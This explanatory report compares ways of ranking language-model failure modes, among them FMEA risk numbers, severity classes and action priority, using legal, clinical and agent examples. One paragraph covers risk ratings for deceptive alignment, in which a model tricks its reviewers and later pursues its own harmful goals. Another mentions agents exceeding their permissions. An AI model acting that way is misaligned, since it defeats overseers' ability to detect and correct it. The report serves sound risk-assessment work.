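# Ranking language model failures: which errors to fix first in different deployments

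## Kinds of model error, kinds of deployment, and what has to be ranked

A large language model is a program that produces text from patterns it learned in an enormous body of writing. Companies build chatbots, research tools and automated agents on these models, and all of these products make many kinds of mistakes, such as giving the wrong year for a real event or citing a court case that never took place. Teams that test a model usually find more kinds of mistakes than they have time to fix, so they have to choose which to work on first.

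A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system fails to do what it should. To rank failure modes, a team needs a list of them and a way to measure how much each one matters. It also needs to know where the model is deployed, because a mistake that a lawyer would quickly catch may go unnoticed in an automated payment system.

### Five types of failure

Fabrication is invented content that a model presents as fact. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to commercial research tools for *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). One tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, described a nonexistent paragraph about filing deadlines in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. The word "hallucination" is too broad to be useful in a ranking, though many people would use it for this error. Magesh and colleagues apply it to any answer that is incorrect or cites a source that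 doesn't support it, while one executive at Westlaw's parent company seemed to reserve it for cases and statutes that don't exist.

Misconception echoing means repeating a common false belief, or accepting a false premise in the user's question. The idea goes back to *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues distinguished two causes of false answers. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 1241 × 123 as 14812 (it is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication well enough. It also answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. In that case the training had succeeded, because it rewarded the model for writing what people write, and people often write this. Lin and colleagues named answers of the second kind "imitative falsehoods".

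Lin and colleagues predicted from this distinction that a larger model should get better at multiplication and worse on the question about knuckles, since it imitates its training text more closely. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. But they wrote the questions to trip up GPT-3, and for about half of the set they threw out the ones it consistently got right, so the 58% is weak evidence of how truthful the model is in ordinary use.

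The test's creators have since removed outdated questions and now recommend a simpler format with one right and one wrong option, according to *DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering model behaviour. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports evidence of contamination, which means that models were probably trained on the questions.

False premises remain a problem in newer models. In the legal study, one question to Ask Practical Law AI misstated Justice Ginsburg's vote on same-sex marriage (she joined the decision that legalised it). The tool did not correct the mistake and added false details of its own. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested the same problem on a larger scale, using about 13,000 claims, each phrased at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article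 with citations. Models that reason step by step before answering, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims overall and 37–70% at the strongest phrasing. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only about 2 to 11 percentage points. These results date from December 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

A recall error is a wrong detail about a real thing, which the model produces from what it learned in training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that names any band other than Oasis has made a recall error. The study separates facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't recall. It tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the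 passage that originally led up to it. A fact counted as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them asked in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25–33%. Those percentages are not the share of ordinary questions that the models get wrong, because missing one of the four questions was enough to fail a fact.

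Many products search a collection of documents for passages that seem relevant and give them to the model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A document retrieval error occurs when the search gives the model a wrong, outdated or incomplete document. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, another legal tool, to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials. The tool relied on a source that defined moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term that sounds similar.

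Omission is leaving out something the reader needed. Lexis+ AI gave the same researchers an answer about a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land, citing a court case but not mentioning that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck down the law in that case. Both the law and the case were real, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would have advised a client on an invalid law. In medicine, *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026), a review of 78 studies, lists the omission of clinically critical information alongside hallucinated content among the risks to safety.

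### Two meanings of "retrieval error"

Researchers use "retrieval error" for two different things. In *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), "retrieval" errors are facts the model got wrong from memory. Expert raters put 35.9% of mistakes in this category, all from models that answered without any document search. In *FAIR-RAG* (2025), which describes a system with a search step, "retrieval failure" means that the search did not find the critical documents. This accounted for 32.5% of that system's errors. In another 31.0%, the model received the right evidence but still gave a flawed answer.

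The two need different repairs. For facts a model never stored, Calderon and colleagues recommend a larger model or broader training data. For facts it stored but can't directly recall, they point to later stages of training and to reasoning before the answer. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of such facts in their models.

Document retrieval errors need different fixes. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri et al., 2025) describes a system that failed to explain why the Philippines has so many typhoons. The software had cut a document into passages, and the one with the answer said "the country" instead of "the Philippines", so the search step scored it as irrelevant. The remedy is to cut documents differently, for instance with some overlap between passages. For other search failures, the paper suggests rewording the query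 before the search, or combining keyword search with search by meaning. A team that sees "retrieval: 30%" on a chart and starts retraining the model may be working on the wrong component. This report therefore uses the terms "recall error" and "document retrieval error", and never "retrieval error" alone.

### Longer lists, and errors that fit several types

Published lists contain many more than five failures. Leung and colleagues name 16 errors in document-search systems and group them by the stage that caused them: splitting up documents, searching, re-sorting the results, or writing the answer. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists 15, grouped by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, its input, or the surrounding software, for example when a model calls a tool that doesn't exist.

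Both lists sort failures by where they start, which helps an engineer find the fault. Deciding what to fix first also requires knowing how a failure affects the reader, and a single cause can have several effects. Leung and colleagues note that when the search step misses a passage, the model may give an incomplete answer, make something up to fill the gap, or decline to answer unnecessarily.

One bad answer can also belong to several types at once. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool answered as if he were real. Its search step found a real case, probably because the plaintiff's surname was Luther, and the tool then attributed the opinion to Wilgarten. The reply combines misconception echoing, document retrieval error and fabrication, so a team that records it under all three will count one failure three times.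 *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a method for repairing retrieval-augmented systems, avoids this by assigning each failure to the earliest component that made it unrecoverable. This rule is somewhat arbitrary, but any ranking that relies on counts needs a rule for assigning each failure to a single category.

### Severity, occurrence and detectability

Severity is how bad the consequence is if someone relies on the error, and it varies widely even within one failure mode. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two attorneys over a brief with AI-generated authorities. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York attorney who also filed false citations. The judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found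 the problem. A single severity figure for "fabrication" therefore averages very unequal outcomes.

Occurrence is how often the failure happens in actual use. Benchmarks are a poor guide to it because their designers include many hard cases. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) read 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found a false premise in about 13%, whereas every question in some benchmarks has one. If models leave 26–42% of false premises unchallenged, as Sathyanathan and colleagues found, then roughly 3 to 6 chatbot answers in 100 would leave one unchallenged. This estimate is crude and probably too high, since many of the claims used to test the models came from a game that rewarded players for writing deceptive ones.

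The gap matters for choosing repairs as well as for counting errors. Wang and colleagues found that methods that catch more false premises also tend to "correct" true ones. When they weighted the results by the 13% figure, simply asking the model the question worked best.

Detectability is how easily a reader, a reviewer or an automatic check catches the error before anyone acts on it. It depends on the checker as much as on the error. Magesh and colleagues argue that a real citation attached to a wrong claim can be more dangerous than an invented case, because the reader has to open the source, understand it and judge its authority to notice the mistake.

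The three measures should stay separate. Severity is the harm an error would do if nobody caught it, so a fabrication that would ruin a case remains severe even if lawyers nearly always catch it.

### Three deployments

A deployment type is the setting in which a model is used, defined by who reads the output, who checks it, and what the system can do. Three types cover much of the range of deployments.

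A consumer chatbot without search talks with the general public about any topic. It can only produce text, and usually only the person who asked checks that text. Document retrieval errors can't happen because there is no search step. Misconception echoing is hard to catch here, because the user who holds the false belief is usually the only person who could notice the chatbot repeating it.

A legal research tool with document search can't file anything in court by itself, and the lawyer who uses it is a trained reader with professional duties of competence and supervision. Together these should be a strong check on errors, but as Magesh and colleagues point out, verifying every proposition and citation by hand uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. Deadlines can also leave little time for checking. The local counsel in the Delaware case said he had received the brief at the last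 minute.

A customer-service agent that issues refunds without review differs from the other two products because its output is a payment. Suppose it looks up last year's refund policy and pays a customer under the old terms. Vinay describes the general pattern as a mismatch with business rules, in which the software accepts an output as valid even though it breaks a rule of the business, and the error triggers no alert. A slightly wrong sentence in the accompanying message hardly matters by comparison. The three products differ so much in their readers, powers and checks that there is no reason to assume one order of repairs suits them all.

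### A worked example

The following figures, for an imaginary legal research tool, are invented to show how different rules treat the same facts.

| Failure mode | Errors per 10,000 answers | Chance of going uncaught | Average loss when uncaught (harm units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 20 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| Misconception echoing | 60 | 0.70 | 100 |
| Document retrieval error | 300 | 0.40 | 20 |
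| Recall error | 800 | 0.50 | 1 |

One harm unit is the average loss from an uncaught recall error, perhaps a few minutes wasted over a wrong date. An uncaught fabrication does a thousand times as much harm, because it can lead to sanctions or a lost case. Lawyers miss only one fabrication in ten, since anyone who looks up an invented case will find nothing. They miss seven in ten echoed misconceptions, because they have no reason to check an answer that agrees with what they already thought.

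Each bad answer counts once, for a total of 1,180 errors in 10,000 answers, or just under 12%. This total seems plausible, because the real tools in the 2024 study gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of deliberately difficult questions. There is no similar evidence for how the errors are split between the rows. Omission has no row, partly to keep the arithmetic short and partly because counting omissions requires someone who knows what the answer should have contained.

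There are four main ways to rank these rows. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from engineering, multiplies ratings for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. A second approach takes the most severe failures first, however rare they are. A third estimates the total harm each failure does. A fourth, common among developers, starts from how often a failure occurs and what the product needs. Applied to the same four rows, these approaches do not all put the same failure first.

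## Multiplying severity, occurrence and detection ratings

In an FMEA, a team lists the ways a system could fail and rates each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. It then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The product of the three ratings lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team starts with the failures that score highest. The detection scale can confuse newcomers because failures that are harder to catch get higher ratings. A 10 is therefore the worst rating on all three scales.

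### From the military to hospitals

The US military set out the procedure in 1949 in MIL-P-1629. NASA's contractors were using versions of it by the early 1960s, and NASA issued its own for the Apollo programme in 1966. A year later the Society of Automotive Engineers, which also writes standards for aircraft, published the first civilian guide. Ford brought the method to the car industry in the 1970s after the scandal over fires in its Pinto, and hospitals began to use it in the 1990s. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) is the latest edition of a standard that first appeared in 1994.

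Analysts who used the 1980 version of the military procedure normally sorted consequences into four categories, from negligible to catastrophic, and paired each category with an estimate of probability. The RPN, which multiplies three ratings, is another way to score the same worksheet. It spread through car-making and medicine, but in 2019 a joint handbook from the American and German car industries replaced it with a table called action priority.

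### Why teams use it

The main attraction of FMEA is that it makes a team look for failures before they happen. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, observe in *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025) that machine learning engineers usually know the remedies for common problems but tend to apply them only when a model performs badly. In an FMEA, the engineers go through every stage of the work and ask what could go wrong at each.

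The RPN also accounts for how easily a failure escapes notice, which a list sorted by frequency or damage leaves out. In *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*, Waseem, Ul Islam and colleagues (2025) rated hazards to health data rather than errors in a model's answers. They gave unauthorised access to clinical data and failures of data integrity the same ratings, about 9 for severity and 8 for occurrence. Integrity failures got a 3 for detection because routine validation tends to catch them early. Unauthorised access got a 6 because sophisticated attacks may go unnoticed at first. The resulting RPNs are 216 for integrity failures and 432 for unauthorised access, a twofold difference due entirely to the detection rating.

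Other people can check the finished table. Schmitt and colleagues expect teams to use theirs as a checklist during development and, after a failure in the field, to see whether they had dealt with the cause. A company can also show the table to an assessor as part of its argument that a product is safe. Waseem and colleagues did their calculations in an ordinary spreadsheet so that people without technical training could audit them.

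FMEA doesn't need a history of failures, because the ratings can come from expert judgement. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes FMEA among the risk-management strategies that don't depend on probabilities. A company about to launch a chatbot has no past claims to estimate losses from, but its staff can probably agree that a wrong drug dose is worse than a clumsy sentence.

All this takes a lot of staff time, and the exercise can turn into paperwork. According to SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a standard that covers software as well as hardware, the result should be better designs, "not forms or databases that are filled out". Teams should also report a significant risk as soon as they find it, even if the document is unfinished.

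### The procedure step by step

The team begins by mapping the process. For a legal research tool, the map might run from the lawyer's question through the document search, the model's answer and the lawyer's reading of it to the brief the lawyer files. It should include the lawyer because some failures come from how people use a tool. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi point out in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (2024) that the level of detail directly affects the analysis, so it needs some thought.

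For every step on the map, the team writes down possible failure modes with their causes and effects. At the search step, the tool might return a case that a higher court has overturned. The cause could be an index that nobody has updated, and the effect could be a brief that relies on invalid law. The team needs the effect to rate severity and the cause to choose a repair. To prompt ideas, Schmitt and colleagues use guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little". When they apply "missing" to the preparation of training data, they identify the risk that poorly handled gaps in the data will bias the model.

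Rating comes next, against a written scale. Mercolli and colleagues advise people from several professions to do this together. In the first round they ignore any checks already in place, so that confidence in those checks doesn't bias the ratings. Other teams collect ratings separately. For Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026), in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, five centres that treat cancer with proton beams each scored the same list of 44 failure modes. (PTCOG is the Particle Therapy Co-Operative Group, an international body for this kind of treatment.)

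The team multiplies each failure's three ratings and works first on the failures with the highest products. A repair can lower any of the ratings. Updating the index of cases more often would lower the occurrence rating for overturned cases, and a warning label on such cases would lower the detection rating. Severity is often the hardest to change, because lowering it usually means limiting what the system can do or what people use it for.

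After the repair, the team rates the failure modes again. The proton therapy study by Emert and colleagues relied on this step to compare three ways of checking a patient's treatment plan. The centres first rated the failure modes with no such check, then with each check in place. Checks based on the machine's log files lowered the overall risk score by 40.3%, physical measurements of the dose by 34.7%, and an independent recalculation of the dose by 8.5%. These percentages compare expert ratings and are not estimates of how many patients would avoid harm. The study also found that a new check brings extra data handling, which can raise the scores of some failure modes before the check itself lowers them.

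Products built on language models probably need new ratings more often than most products, because their parts change frequently. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend documenting every change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow and retesting whatever it affects, since evidence about the old configuration may no longer hold.

### A rating scale with percentage thresholds

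The proton therapy centres used a scale from TG-100, a report on radiotherapy safety by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Emert and colleagues reproduce it in full:

| Rating | How often the failure occurs | Severity of the consequence | Chance of going undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | No effect | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.02% | Inconvenience | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.05% | Inconvenience | 0.5% |
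| 4 | 0.1% | Minor error in the dose | 1% |
| 5 | Under 0.2% | Limited toxicity, or too low a dose to the tumour | 2% |
| 6 | Under 0.5% | As for 5 | 5% |
| 7 | Under 1% | Potentially serious toxicity or underdose | 10% |
| 8 | Under 2% | As for 7 | 15% |
| 9 | Under 5% | Possibly very serious toxicity or underdose | 20% |
| 10 | Over 5% | Catastrophic | Over 20% |

Raising a rating from 1 to 2 doubles the failure rate on the occurrence scale but multiplies the chance of a miss by 20 on the detection scale. Emert and colleagues acknowledge that both scales are highly non-linear. They kept the usual multiplication for consistency and convenience, despite its known mathematical problems.

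The scale also assumes that failures are rare. A failure that happens more than 5% of the time gets a 10 for occurrence, and one that people miss more than 20% of the time gets a 10 for detection. Such rates would be terrible in a hospital, but they are ordinary for language models. The best and the worst of the reasoning models that Sathyanathan and colleagues tested on false claims would both get a 10 for occurrence, so a team couldn't use this scale to see whether a repair had helped.

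A team that works on language models therefore needs a scale with wider bands, and may also need new definitions. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) uses its own criteria for severity, occurrence and detection because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning.

### FMEA tables for AI systems

Mercolli and colleagues built a small FMEA around a simplified hospital workflow. An AI system marks possible tumours on a scan, and a doctor interprets the result and decides on treatment. Some of their rows are:

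| Cause of failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust model | 8 | 3 | 10 | 240 |
| Human error in interpreting the data | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |
| Improper input to the model | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Network failure | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Hardware failure | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A non-robust model copes badly with errors or variations in its input. It gets the highest detection rating because it may leave a tumour unmarked, with no sign to the doctor that something is wrong. A hardware failure can delay treatment, which is moderately serious, but it is rare and staff will almost certainly notice it. The human error scores half as much as the non-robust model, even though its consequence is the worst possible, because colleagues have a fair chance of catching it.

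The score of 240 is partly due to Mercolli and colleagues' assumption that the model was unreliable, which they made because their hypothetical clinic knew nothing about its robustness or certification. They want vendors to share their test results so that clinics don't have to assume the worst. They would also lower the detection rating in a second round if the clinic had good safeguards, such as a second person to sign off each decision. Cutting that rating from 10 to 5 would reduce the score to 120, the same as the score for human error.

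Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, examined the Radiation Planning Assistant, which outlines organs and tumours on a scan and produces a radiotherapy plan. Experts had already analysed it twice, listing 68 failure modes the first time and 290 the second. Nair and colleagues asked four language models for more and, of the 190 suggestions, kept 79 that were new and made sense.

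The experts gave the highest RPN, 360, to a quality check that staff skip because they assume the software has already done it (severity 8, occurrence 5, detection 9). The next two failures also involved staff leaving a check to someone else. Biased output for particular ethnic groups, a fault in the AI itself, came fourth with 105. A test that graded only the system's outlines and plans would have missed the top three, which is a good reason to map the whole process.

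The language models were less useful for rating the failures than for finding them. Their average RPN was 110, against 36 from the experts, mainly because their ratings for severity and difficulty of detection were higher. An earlier study of the same system had treated RPNs above 125 as high risk. With an average so close to that threshold, the models' ratings would do little to help a team tell the urgent failures from the rest.

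Separate research uses AI to write FMEAs for other products, such as vehicles. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work, and *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) combines a language model with human validation.

Teams can also apply FMEA to model development. The template in *Introducing The ML FMEA* divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after launch, and lists failure modes, causes and remedies for each. For example, slow data collection can leave a model trained on outdated information, such as road scenes from the wrong season, and the remedy is to specify in advance when and where to collect the data. Teams supply their own ratings. In 2025 Schmitt and colleagues had no worked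 example showing that the method helped. The 2026 follow-up presents applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, and adds a preliminary step in which the team defines the problem and analyses hazards to the whole system.

Agents and document-search tools add failures caused by interactions between parts. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed. In their version of the method, AI-FMEA, they therefore look for failures at four levels: the technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct (for example, whether it exceeds its permissions), and the network of agents and people around it.

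The most speculative application is in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025). They rate deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to satisfy its human reviewers by tricking them and later takes harmful actions in pursuit of its own goals. Using words instead of numbers, they rate its severity as catastrophic, its occurrence as low but non-zero, and its chance of detection as extremely low. They call the combined score extreme, but a numerical score might not be, because the low occurrence rating shrinks the product. For example, ratings of 10, 2 and 10 multiply to 200 out of 1,000, less than Mercolli and colleagues gave an unreliable scan reader.

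None of these tables shows whether to fix fabrication or recall errors first. Mercolli and colleagues, for example, put every wrong output under "faulty model prediction" and divide that category by cause. A team that wants to compare kinds of wrong answer has to add a row for each kind.

### The legal research tool ranked by RPN

Suppose the team behind the imaginary legal research tool writes a scale to suit its own error rates. A detection rating of 3 covers errors that lawyers miss about 10% of the time, and an 8 covers those they miss about 70% of the time. The ratings describe the tool as lawyers already use it, with their usual checks.

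| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception echoing | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 |
| Document retrieval error | 4 | 7 | 6 | 168 |
| Recall error | 2 | 9 | 7 | 126 |
| Fabrication | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |

Misconception echoing ranks first because it is moderately serious and lawyers rarely notice it, though other failures are more harmful or more common. Fabrication, such as inventing court cases, ranks last despite having the highest severity rating, because it is uncommon and lawyers usually catch it. It ranks below even recall errors, which typically waste a few minutes.

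This order depends on the team's scale. On the radiotherapy scale, the same error rates would give fabrication a 6 for occurrence and a 7 for detection. With severity ratings unchanged, fabrication would score 378 and come second, behind misconception echoing (420) and ahead of document retrieval error (360) and recall error (200). The lawyers' 10% miss rate for fabrications is low compared with their miss rates for the tool's other errors, but high by the standards of a radiotherapy clinic. The other three failures would all get the maximum detection rating of 10, so that rating would no longer distinguish them.

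Using its own scale, the team would start with misconception echoing. It might add a step that compares the assumptions in a lawyer's question with the documents the tool has found and displays a warning when they conflict. If that lowered the detection rating from 8 to 4, the RPN would fall from 240 to 120. The next failure to fix would be document retrieval error, which has an RPN of 168.

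## Ranking by severity first

In the worked example, the RPN ranked fabrication last despite its high severity. A severity-first rule is meant to prevent this. The team ranks failures first by how bad their consequences are, and only then, if at all, by how often they happen and how easily people catch them.

### The case for letting severity decide

Multiplying the three ratings treats them as interchangeable. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, compares two failures with an RPN of 120. One is rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection, so it threatens life or limb, but an excellent check usually catches it. The other is rated 2, 6 and 10, so customers would barely notice it, but there is hardly any check for it. A team that ranks by RPN would treat the two as equally urgent.

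The ratings that lower the first failure's score may also be the least reliable, because rare failures are hard to count. If the imaginary legal research tool fabricates something in 20 of every 10,000 answers, a test of 200 questions has a 67% chance of finding no fabrications. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard also known as MIL-STD-882E, calls determining the probability that a single software function will fail "difficult at best" and rules out basing the estimate on historical data.

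Experts also disagree about detection ratings. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres rated 63 possible failures in radiotherapy and found it harder to agree on detection than on severity or occurrence, even after discussing their differences. This is a good reason to give detection less weight, but weaker support for putting severity ahead of occurrence. People may also disagree about the severity of a language model's errors.

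Another argument for ranking by severity first is that some harms can't be undone. A company can apologise for many small errors and refund the customers, but it can't reverse a death or a client's lost case. Someone who accepts this argument will want to remove the worst failures first even when the estimates of their frequency are good.

### Strict ordering

The simplest severity-first rule sorts failures by severity and uses occurrence only to break ties, much as a dictionary looks at the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. In the worked example this gives:

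1. Fabrication (severity 9)
2. Misconception echoing (6)
3. Document retrieval error (4)
4. Recall error (2)

No two failures tie, so occurrence has no influence. Fabrication would stay first even if it happened in only one answer in a million.

Broader severity classes would give occurrence more influence. If the team put all ratings from 4 to 6 in one class, misconception echoing and document retrieval error would tie on severity, and document retrieval error would move up to second place because it is five times as common. The team should set the boundaries before it looks at the results, or it could choose the ones that produce the order it wanted.

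### Severity classes with required responses

MIL-STD-882E has four severity classes. A catastrophic hazard could cause a death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cause an injury that keeps someone off work for at least a day, or a loss of at least $100,000. Anything less severe is negligible. The standard also has criteria for environmental damage.

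The analyst combines the class with a probability to find the level of risk:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Before anyone is exposed to a known hazard, an official with the right authority must formally accept the remaining risk. If that risk is rated Serious or High, a representative of the users must also agree.

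Rarity can lower the risk level of a catastrophic hazard, but only to Medium. Even an improbable hazard, which generally means one with a chance of less than one in a million, stays at that level unless the designers eliminate it. The Department of Defense also advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training or protective equipment for catastrophic and critical hazards. By the same reasoning, a notice telling lawyers to check every citation would not be enough to deal with fabrication.

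A team that builds language model products would have to redefine the severity classes. The New York attorney had to pay nearly $39,000 over false citations, a loss that counts as negligible under the military's financial criteria. The standard allows other definitions with formal approval.

For software, the standard has a second table that replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. The highest level is for software that acts on its own, with no chance for anyone to step in before an accident. If such software could cause a death, its developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. If the software only gives an operator information, and the operator doesn't need to act to avoid an accident, they can skip analysing the design and code.

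The military wrote this table for software that controls hardware, but the idea also applies to language models. A company knows what an agent has permission to do long before it can measure how often the agent fails. If their failures were equally severe, an agent that issues refunds without review would need stricter checks than a research tool that only produces text for a lawyer to read.

### Aviation's inverse rule

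Aviation regulators set a maximum probability for each class of failure severity. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, lowers that maximum by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity. A minor failure, which might cause some discomfort, may happen at most about once in 1,000 flight hours. A major failure, which might injure people, may happen about once in 100,000 hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure, which could kill a small number of people, and about once in a billion for a catastrophic one, with multiple deaths.

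This rule gives every failure its own target, so a manufacturer can't excuse one failure by pointing to a worse one. The FAA generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, because the analysis is too uncertain. The design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

A similar requirement for the legal research tool might be two independent checks on every cited case before it reaches a court. For example, the software could look up each citation in a database, and the lawyer could then open the cited case. This would reduce the danger even if nobody knew exactly how often the model invents cases.

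### Action priority

The car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with a table called action priority. *An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment* (Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the handbook's publishers, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the German car industry's association (VDA), made the change partly because very different failures could have the same RPN.

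The team rates each failure as before, but looks up the combination of ratings in a table instead of multiplying them. The table gives most weight to severity and least to detection. If the result is High, the team must act or explain in writing why the existing controls are good enough. If it is Medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is Low, the team can choose whether to act. Barsalou's two failures, each with an RPN of 120, are rated High and Low.

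These are the parts of the table, as Barsalou reproduces it, that apply to the worked example ("D" is the detection rating):

| Occurrence | Severity 2–3 | Severity 4–6 | Severity 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Low if D is 1–4, otherwise Medium | Medium if D is 1–4, otherwise High | High |
| 6–7 | Low | Low if D is 1, otherwise Medium | High |
| 4–5 | Low | Low if D is 1–6, otherwise Medium | Medium if D is 1, otherwise High |
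| 2–3 | Low | Low | Low if D is 1–4, Medium if 5–6, High if 7–10 |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low |

Action priority can reduce work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of ratings and found that 3,199 had a High priority, while 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, a threshold that some guides recommend. Acting on every Medium as well eliminated this reduction. In *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy*, Kornek and Bert (2024) simulated repairs until each failure was acceptable, which took an average of 1.7 repairs per failure under action priority and 3.6 under the RPN. Neither simulation can show whether the repairs that action priority skipped would have prevented harm.

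A comparison on real hospital ratings gives some reason for concern that action priority misses severe failures. Rangel and colleagues used it to select failures rated High or Medium, and used an older method to select those with either an RPN in the top quarter or a severity of at least 8. Action priority selected 7 of the 63 failures. The older method selected the same 7 plus 23 others, 16 of which had a severity of 8 or 9, including a collision between the machine and a patient.

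This happened because the action priority table rates every failure with an occurrence rating of 1 as Low, even one that would kill someone. The military's table is stricter and never rates a rare catastrophe below Medium.

Rangel and colleagues nevertheless prefer action priority, which they found easier to use and less sensitive to differences between raters. Their own figures make the second advantage doubtful. Depending on how they combined the nine physicists' ratings, action priority selected 7, 8 or 38 failures, while the older method selected between 24 and 30. The older method is bound to be steadier, since it always takes the top quarter. The physicists' use of a radiotherapy scale may also have affected the results. Kornek and Bert caution that teams should review the action priority table before using it with any scale other than the handbook's.

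The same caution applies to the legal research tool, whose team wrote its own scale. With the ratings unchanged, the table gives:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 | High |
| Misconception echoing | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 | Medium |
| Document retrieval error | 4 | 7 | 6 | 168 | Medium |
| Recall error | 2 | 9 | 7 | 126 | Medium |

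Fabrication has the lowest RPN but is the only failure with a High priority. The other three tie, so the team needs another rule to rank them.

If the team had rated fabrication's occurrence 3 instead of 4, its priority would have dropped straight from High to Low, moving it from first place to last. The ranking also depends on the choice of scale. On the radiotherapy scale, document retrieval error would be rated 9 for occurrence and 10 for detection, and would join fabrication in the High group.

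### Sorting an AI agent's failures by severity

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tried severity classes on an AI agent. Four of the five authors work at Reins AI, whose business is making agents reliable, so they have a commercial interest in the approach.

They adapted their classes from MIL-STD-882E and attached a response to each:

| Level | Meaning | Response |
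|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The whole process is compromised | Stop automated processing and escalate at once |
| L2, critical | Results are materially wrong or miss something significant | A person reviews them before anyone relies on them |
| L3, marginal | Results are worse but usable | Check samples from time to time |
| L4, negligible | Little practical effect | Handle automatically or put off |

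The full method rates severity, probability and exposure. Exposure means how much of the system a failure affects and for how long, and it replaces FMEA's detection rating. In the experiment, however, only severity determined where each finding went, because a single artificial test can't supply realistic figures for probability or exposure.

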